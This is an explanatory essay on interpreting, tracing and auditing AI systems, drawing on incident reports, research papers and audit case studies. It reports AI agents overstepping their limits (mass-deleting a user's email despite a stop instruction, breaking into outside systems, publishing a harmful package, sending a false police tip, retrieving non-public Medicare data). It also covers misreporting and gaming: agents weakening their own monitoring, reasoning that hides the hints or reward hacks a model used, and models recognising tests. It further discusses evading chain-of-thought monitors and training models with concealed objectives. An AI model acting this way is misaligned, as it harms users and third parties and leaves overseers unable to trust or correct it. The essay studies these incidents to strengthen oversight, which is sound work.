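Language models represent far more than mazes, and it is less clear which parts researchers should examine. The simplest candidate is the neuron, a unit that computes one number. For several years, most researchers have believed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make models much harder to interpret than if each neuron represented one concept.

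Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in small networks how this can happen. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give each feature its own combination of the two:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect A, the next layer can read neuron 1 and treat negative numbers as zero. It gets 1 when only A is present, and 0 when only B or only C is. If A and B occur together, it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a weaker signal. This arrangement fits three features into two neurons and works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But neuron 1 responds to all three features, so anyone who studied only that neuron would struggle to say what it was for.

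In larger networks, too, some neurons can be understood on their own, but others cannot. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting circuit containing a neuron that responds specifically to cars. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Researchers have therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate a model's activity into individual features. They have found many recognisable features in large language models this way. However, a sparse autoencoder reproduces the original activity only approximately, so Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies to it too.

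Even if researchers could identify every feature correctly, they would still have to work out how thousands of them combine to produce one decision.

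## Can records and a system's own explanations show why it acted?

When an agent does something unexpected, its user can seldom examine the features inside its model but can read whatever records exist and ask the agent for an explanation. What happened, what caused it and how the agent explains it are separate questions, and the agent's explanation can be wrong even when its records are complete.

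### An apology that explains little

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, described on X how an agent had deleted hundreds of her emails. The agent was OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own computers. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting in bulk and continued even after she told it to stop from her phone. She had to run to the computer to end it.

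Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary apparently left out the instruction to wait.

When she asked afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated it. This apparent confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Her question put the instruction back into the model's input, so the model could refer to it whether or not it had been there during the deletions. The reply also came from a new run of the model, which had access to the text in its history but not to its earlier calculations. And models learn from human conversation, in which people who have upset someone usually apologise. If Yue was right about the summary, the agent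 no longer had the instruction when it made the deletions, so it could not have knowingly violated it.

Her explanation is the more plausible of the two, but it is still an inference. To check it, someone would need the exact text the model received just before the first deletion.

### What a useful trace contains

A trace should therefore include everything the model receives at each step: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request (which may be a small part of the input), documents, and any summary that replaced them. It should give the versions of the model and the harness, because developers change both. It should also record the permissions in force at the time and every tool call in full, with its result. It should show who gave each approval and what that person saw. Events should have timestamps so that investigators can put them in order and match them with other systems'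 records.

The trace also needs to be stored where the agent cannot alter it. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the monitoring of their own activity.

Here is an invented trace of a case like Yue's.

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Session starts | Model version 4.2, harness version 1.8; permission to read, archive and delete email |
| 09:00:05 | Request arrives | Suggest old messages to delete, then wait for approval |
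| 09:00:09 | Tool call | List the inbox; result: 3,140 messages |
| 09:14:30 | Harness shortens the history | New summary: "User wants old promotional messages cleared out" |
| 09:14:41 | Tool call | Delete 212 messages; approval not required |
| 09:14:43 | Result | 212 messages deleted |
| 09:20:14 | Message sent | Apology for ignoring the instruction to wait, after a complaint |

An investigator can establish from the trace that the agent deleted 212 messages eleven seconds after the harness shortened its history, and that the summary omitted the instruction to wait. The trace also shows that nobody had set the software to require approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. It includes the agent's apology, but this establishes only that the agent sent it.

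The trace does not show why the model responded to that summary with a deletion. Lozi and colleagues could follow their trace of the Linux scheduler back to a rule in the code, but an agent's trace leads back to a model that nobody can read in the same way. The trace also does not show what the agent would have done if it had still had the instruction, since agents sometimes exceed their authority even when they have the instruction.

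The investigator can test this by running the model again from 09:14:30 with a simulated inbox. Suppose it deletes messages in 92 of 100 runs with the original summary, but in only 6 of 100 when the missing instruction is restored. The omission made a large difference. If restoring the instruction never causes a deletion, about 93% of the deletions made with the original summary (1 − 6/92) depended on the omission. For the actual deletion, this figure is only the probability that it depended on the omission, because the model's output is partly random. The test is possible only if the trace kept the full summary and the developer kept that version of the model.

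### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A trace that includes this text may give a plausible explanation of an action without being faithful to its actual cause, because the model generates the reasoning in the same way as the rest of its text and training often rewards only the final result.

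Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. They kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Nothing else in the question had changed, so the hint must have caused most of these switches. They then counted how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

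Some switches happen by chance, and the researchers corrected for that. Suppose a question has four options, and the model switches to the hinted one 20% of the time and to the other two a combined 4% of the time, or 2% each. Then about 2 in every 20 switches to the hinted answer are probably chance. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 22.5% of all switches to the hinted answer, dividing by the remaining 0.9 gives a corrected rate of 25%.

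Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for hints that a model should not use, such as an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. Brevity does not explain the omissions, since reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average. The researchers also trained a model in six settings with a flawed reward. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

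These results show that a model may have had a suspicious reason for acting even if it stated none. They are weaker evidence about long tasks, because a model can use a hint like the professor's remark without writing out any steps. It is more likely to need written steps for a long task, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied by distinguishing reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have reached anyway from reasoning the model needs to reach it. When the harmful part of a task was hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide it from a monitor that read those steps. They succeeded only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or training against the monitor.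 When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to use, the reasoning almost always showed the model working through them.

Incomplete written reasoning may explain a system's action poorly but still be good enough for detection, because a monitor can raise an alarm without a full account of the cause. However, this protection depends on the task being too hard for the system to do without writing anything down, and which tasks are that hard may change as models improve.

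### An investigation that revised its conclusion

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described models that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts had described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the internet open. The company concluded that the models had mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Its main evidence was that the models repeatedly described the systems that way in their reasoning.

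In September Anthropic withdrew that claim, conceding that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs when its only evidence was their own statements. In the most troubling case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Investigators now had several ways to check the model's account of the simulation.

Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such a sign in its reasoning for about 1% of actions. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies had to answer the question and the original reasoning often did not discuss it. But it shows that the model could recognise the evidence.

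Investigators also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. The model admitted possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-up questions, and 27% of the time when the question promised that no operator would read the answer. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. An agent's answer to "why did you do that?" evidently depends on how and when someone asks, which is another reason to distrust the apology to Yue.

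The most informative tests changed the evidence and ran the model again. At one point just before the harmful plan began, the model wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of runs. Adding signs that it was real raised that share to about 88%, but the share of runs in which the model acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the belief in a simulation had caused the behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed it. Only an explicit statement that the connection led to the live internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

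In another test, the investigators inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three more rounds of its own activity followed. The Meta researcher's instruction had apparently vanished from the agent's text, but this test suggests that an instruction can lose much of its effect while it is still there. A trace that contains an instruction therefore does not prove that the instruction was still influencing the agent.

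These reruns are limited because an edited transcript differs from the original situation and may carry over harmful behaviour from earlier steps. Other language models graded most of the answers, and people could not check them all. Anthropic also looked at Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, though one of the tools used for this produces descriptions that may be invented. Anthropic called what it found "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and did not find that the model had deliberately lied.

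Anthropic also tested whether monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have caught the incidents. They caught all but the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The reply from Google DeepMind therefore holds for most of these cases, but not for the most serious one. The reasoning showed the model's plan, but its misleading account of the circumstances made the plan look harmless. A monitor that also checked the network connection would not have had to rely on that account.

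### How long incidents went unnoticed

All of these methods start with someone opening the trace. In four disclosures from 2026, that took between several weeks and several months.

| Incident | Took place | Developer identified it | Developer notified those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to outside systems by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |
| Access to three organisations by other Claude models | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27 |
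| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police by Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 |

The developers already had the records of these incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its security tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found the first three cases within a day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. But Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access, which included the January incident. Staff found that incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine.

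The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review them at one minute each. Developers therefore have little choice but to let models read most of the records, even though reasoning like Mythos 5's can mislead a model that reads it.

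Anthropic later described less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. The paper covers four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves.

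Claude Haiku 4.5 had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, including a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It submitted the site's form, writing as someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description near the scene. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

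Anthropic found the tip in its logs 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. It said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, though according to the police it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then looked in the site's records and found it marked as spam. Anthropic's trace could show that the model had sent the form, but only the police could confirm that no detective had received it. Their copy had no name or contact details, so the police could not have learned from it that software had written the tip.

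Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content for its task. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the cause, and the police received a first-person claim about a murder. Anthropic gives a more specific explanation for another test, in which Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times submitted them. The company says Claude expected a further confirmation page. Investigators could check that explanation by telling the model there is no such page and counting how often it still submits the forms.

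Anthropic's agents submitted other forms while the police tip was still unread. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. Novaknown dates 19 of these to August. If someone had read the July trace promptly, the company might have changed the tests before August. It has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests.

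Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates of the Medicare case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI waited 29 more days before it emailed a warning to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and the delay continued after that.

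The email went to an address for tips from the public at 2:42 in the morning. The agency noticed it during a routine check almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

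OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The agency could not simply rely on that, because the review was OpenAI's own. The agency's staff needed until September 15 just to confirm that the portal had the weakness.

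## What can an audit establish?

An audit is a planned version of the checking that Services Australia had to improvise after the Medicare breach. It needs a standard, a scope, access, tests, a finding, and someone obliged to respond to it.

An audit of the Kubernetes autoscaler might use the standard that no program runs out of memory on more than one day in a hundred. The audit's scope is the set of programs and months it covers. The auditors might get access only to records of failures, or also to the settings and code, and they could test the autoscaler by replaying old workloads. Their finding is whether it met the standard. If it did not, a particular engineer has to fix it, switch it off or justify leaving it on. Without a standard, the auditors could describe the autoscaler but not fail it. If no engineer had to respond, a failed audit would have no effect.

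An audit's result can depend on which standard of fairness it applies. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a secret formula for predicting arrests, wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, notes that this disparity follows mathematically when the groups have different arrest rates and a given score must indicate the same risk for everyone.

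| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk and later arrested | 300 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people never arrested who were rated high-risk | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

This system would pass an audit that requires high-risk ratings to be equally reliable in both groups, but it would fail one that requires harmless people in both groups to be equally likely to be rated high-risk.

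### Who does the auditing

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, from external ones, which may or may not have its permission. Organisations often commission the external auditors they permit, and those auditors may want their business again. An auditor without permission is the most independent but has to rely on whatever evidence it can obtain.

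Internal auditors usually have the best access, and they can ask a colleague what a log entry means, but they also share their employer's assumptions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the example of the January break-in that the company's own search missed.

Organisations can combine internal and external review. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic published reviews of the report by two of its own researchers and by METR. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about whether its training methods could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. But METR had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it did not think its methods would withstand a developer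 trying to manipulate the review.

### Kroll's argument

An auditor can ask why an opaque system was judged fit for its purpose without reading its mechanism. Someone made that judgment and must have had reasons, so Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, does not accept it as an excuse when owners say that nobody can understand the system. The auditor can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how they checked that the finished system met its goals, then compare the system's inputs and outputs with what the designers intended.

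In one of Kroll's examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. A reviewer can reject that model without examining its weights, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and borrowers could easily buy them. Kroll prefers this kind of scrutiny to a legal right to have each decision explained, since an explanation of one refusal would not reveal that the model was refusing a whole group. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for an owner to deploy technology that is inadequate for its purpose.

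This argument is a good answer to an owner who has not examined the system. Most of the Linux scheduler's faults became clear once somebody wrote down what it was supposed to achieve and measured whether it did. Kroll also sees two limits to the argument. The people who need design records often cannot get them, and good evidence achieves nothing if the authorities fail to act on it.

Audits are also limited when a system's policy is learned. CoinRun's designers could have answered all of Kroll's questions. They had a clear purpose and a reward that matched it, and the character passed its tests, but it had learned to go right instead of going to the coin. With an AI agent, even the purpose is uncertain, because each user brings a new one, and no one can certify that the agent is fit for all of them. Auditors can then only examine outcomes, which reveal only failures common enough to turn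 up.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became surprising. Taking 5% as the cut-off gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

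For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

An audit can put a 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the system never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once. The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be lower, which would depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

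Whether a bound of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the system acts. At VERA's pace of one decision every five seconds, a program with a failure rate at that bound would fail once or twice a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If an auditor runs 30 tasks a thousand times each, and the system either always passes a given task or always fails it, the 30,000 runs count as only 30 independent trials. The bound for a new task of the same kind is then about 10%.

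### When the next case is different

The calculation assumes that the system will meet the same mixture of situations in use as it did in testing. Suppose it has earned its bound of 1 in 10,000, but 1% of real cases are of a kind that the auditors never tried, and it fails on a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate could be

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

or eleven times the bound. More trials of the old kind would not have helped.

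An update raises a similar problem, because the clean record is from the old version. Engineers may have good reason to think a change is too small to matter, but that reason comes from what they know about the change, not from the 30,000 trials. An audit of an AI agent may therefore soon be out of date.

Worse, a system may behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations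 more often than the company believes.

If a system recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and behaves well in all of those, only the others are informative, and the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*)

If the system recognises 90% of tests as tests, 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, auditors learn nothing from the trials about how it behaves elsewhere. Auditors seldom know what share of tests the system recognises, which is one reason they want to see more than its answers.

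### Searching for a planted objective

To find out how much access helps, researchers need a system whose hidden objective they already know. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes one made at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that this training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

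Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three of them had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders to look for telling features in the model's activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

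The result is only weak evidence that black-box access is not enough. If one of the four teams was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team. That team also lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which it needed. The data may have mattered a lot here, because the researchers had planted the objective by writing documents about it. An objective that arose by accident, like CoinRun's, would leave no such documents to find.

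In a follow-up, researchers who already knew the answer found that the model revealed much more when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned secrecy only in its role as the assistant. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights, though many commercial services would not allow it. The teams also knew there was something to find, which ordinary auditors cannot assume. An ordinary auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the audit has failed or the model is sound.

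### Uber's pay, from the drivers' own records

When Uber started in Britain, it charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, in which it calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, using factors that it only partly discloses. It also stopped showing drivers the fare and forbade them to ask passengers about it.

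Binns and colleagues audited the new system without Uber's permission. European and British data protection law lets people obtain the data a company holds on them, and 258 drivers had obtained theirs through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit. Each response contained 40 to 45 files, mostly tables from Uber's internal systems. Together, the files covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. They had no number linking a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched the two by time. Fifteen drivers helped decide what to measure.

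| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share | 25% | 29% |
| Driver's hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation, with no deduction for costs such as fuel. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

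Uber had said that its average share was stable, and the drivers' records confirm this. But its revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38% from the period before February 2022, because it took a larger percentage of higher fares. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. At a fixed 25%, Uber keeps £12.50. If it instead takes 10% of the £10 fare and 40% of the £40 fare, its average share is still 25%, but it keeps £1 + £16 = £17. Binns and colleagues found this pattern, with Uber's share rising with the fare and passing 50% on some trips. No driver could have seen it from their own payslips or from the weekly averages that Uber later began to show drivers.

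The researchers also tested whether experience of the old system still helped. They trained simple models to predict pay from more than 60 facts about a trip, and scored them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, and one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. After the change, an audit of the old pricing would have been about as useful as drivers' experience of it. But a score as low as −54 is suspicious. A model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips, and in February 2022 Uber had changed how it recorded fares and commissions, so part of the drop may come from the records rather than the prices.

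The drivers volunteered for the audit, possibly because they were already unhappy with Uber. Uber was also recruiting during these years, and demand and traffic changed, so Binns and colleagues do not attribute the fall in pay to dynamic pricing alone. They can draw firmer conclusions about Uber's share of each fare, which its pricing determines directly. The files do not show the pricing rule or why Uber chose it.

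### New York's law on hiring software

No one was obliged to respond to the audit of Uber. New York City tried to create such an obligation by law. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias. An employer must have an outside auditor check the software no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants.

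The auditor's main task is to compute

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

for groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the software passes 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.67. The law sets no minimum. An employer whose software produced a ratio of 0.1 would satisfy it by publishing that number, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audit's practical force therefore depends on people reading the results.

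For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website uses no such software, has decided that its software is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

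New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its software nor posted an audit, which is when enforcement matters most. Many applicants did not know that software was screening them, so they could not complain about it.

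A public body had to answer the Comptroller's audit, unlike the employers' audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. But the 17 cases are possible failures to publish or notify. They do not show whether anyone's hiring software was biased, and the Comptroller's staff were not testing for that.

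### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It divides the case into eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and that any hidden misalignment is unlikely to be severe and pervasive. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and details of method in response to its comments.

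METR's best guess was that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues reached this estimate mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

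The agreement is therefore much narrower than it sounds. A finding that rests on what models cannot yet do holds only until they can do it, and someone must first establish what that is. In June METR (2026) had given Mythos 5, one of the two main models in the risk report, 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. However, it misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task, so METR still judged it unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic as well as on the tests.

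An auditor can agree with a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. When METR (2026) reviewed the February edition's section on models automating research and development, it accepted that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A staff survey in the report was small and loosely worded, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

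For the August edition of the same section, METR had far more access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by July.

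### What more access adds

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit has to establish. The Uber researchers had no code, but their questions were about money, and records from inside the company answered most of them. Screenshots from drivers' phones would not have been enough, because they left out the fares. The teams in the planted-objective exercise had to explain a model's behaviour, and those with access to its weights and data did so. METR's October reviewers could check whether an argument was coherent, but not the evidence for it.

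White-box access does not guarantee a conclusive audit, because auditors who have a large model's weights still depend on imperfect tools and have limited time. Good access also includes training data, monitoring logs and staff who can answer questions, which may be as useful as the weights.

Developers have reasons for restricting all this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious users and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are much stronger reasons against publishing the information than against showing it to an auditor bound to secrecy. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it announced at the same time that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company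 nor depend on it financially.

Under the new terms, Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that information was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

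Readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but the evidence is as opaque to them as before. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI developers, because companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk. If the evidence stays private, outside researchers cannot help develop such methods. This objection is especially strong here because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

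## What does the law require to be recorded, explained and supervised?

Uber's drivers could check their pay because European and British law entitled them to the data the company held about them. Other laws require a company to explain a decision, appoint someone to supervise its software, or limit what the software can do. Whether people should demand data, an explanation, a supervisor or a limit depends on what they need it for.

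### Why would anyone be owed an explanation?

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and a judge sentenced him to six years. One of the judge's stated reasons was a high-risk score from COMPAS, the secret formula that ProPublica and Rudin examined. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the software had produced it.

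*Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) uses the case to introduce three problems that opacity causes for regulators. Opacity can lead to worse decisions, because errors go uncorrected and people who expect no scrutiny have less reason to take care. It can hide impermissible decisions, such as those based on race or gender. It can also make a decision illegitimate even if the result is right, because a court's authority depends partly on giving reasons that the losing side can challenge.

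Statistics about outcomes can reveal the first problem and often the second, but not the third. Chesterman accepts that doctors may use a drug whose workings nobody understands if trials show that it helps. But a defendant is entitled to a judgement on the individual case rather than a forecast based on other people's cases. Wisconsin's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the sentence in 2016, though it required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges of the scores' limitations, including the secrecy of the formula.

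Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, gives another reason, which applies even if a system is accurate, fair and open to appeal. Suppose software called GOV-1 selects people for every government job, and does it better than any committee could. The government takes responsibility for mistakes, and rejected applicants can ask for a second opinion. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weights the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to aim for higher grades or join an exchange programme. Vaassen argues that this undermines the student's personal autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own plans.

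Vaassen argues that applicants need to know only which changes would reliably affect the software's decision, for example that a better reference would have got them the job. They can reasonably ask a committee for the same. This answers the objection that demanding explanations from software is a double standard, since committees are opaque too and nobody expects them to explain what happened in their members' brains. But it also narrows the argument, because knowing what would have changed the result is of little use to people who cannot change the relevant facts. Loomis could not undo his earlier convictions, so Chesterman's point about legitimacy supports his complaint better.

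Companies also object that people who know the criteria will game them. Cofone replies in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that this is a danger only if people can change what the system measures, can do so with little effort or expense, and do not become better candidates as a result. Someone who pays every bill on time for years to score well on a credit model has become a better credit risk. All three conditions hold for the well-dressed borrowers in Kroll's example, but that credit model was unfit for use anyway.

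### A court order against secrecy

Secrecy is in one respect the easiest kind of opacity for the law to deal with, because someone already has the information and a judge can order them to hand it over. A judge has ordered the American insurer UnitedHealth to hand over documents in a case over nH Predict, a program that predicts how long elderly patients will need care after they leave hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. The insurance documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the families allege that the company used the software instead. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

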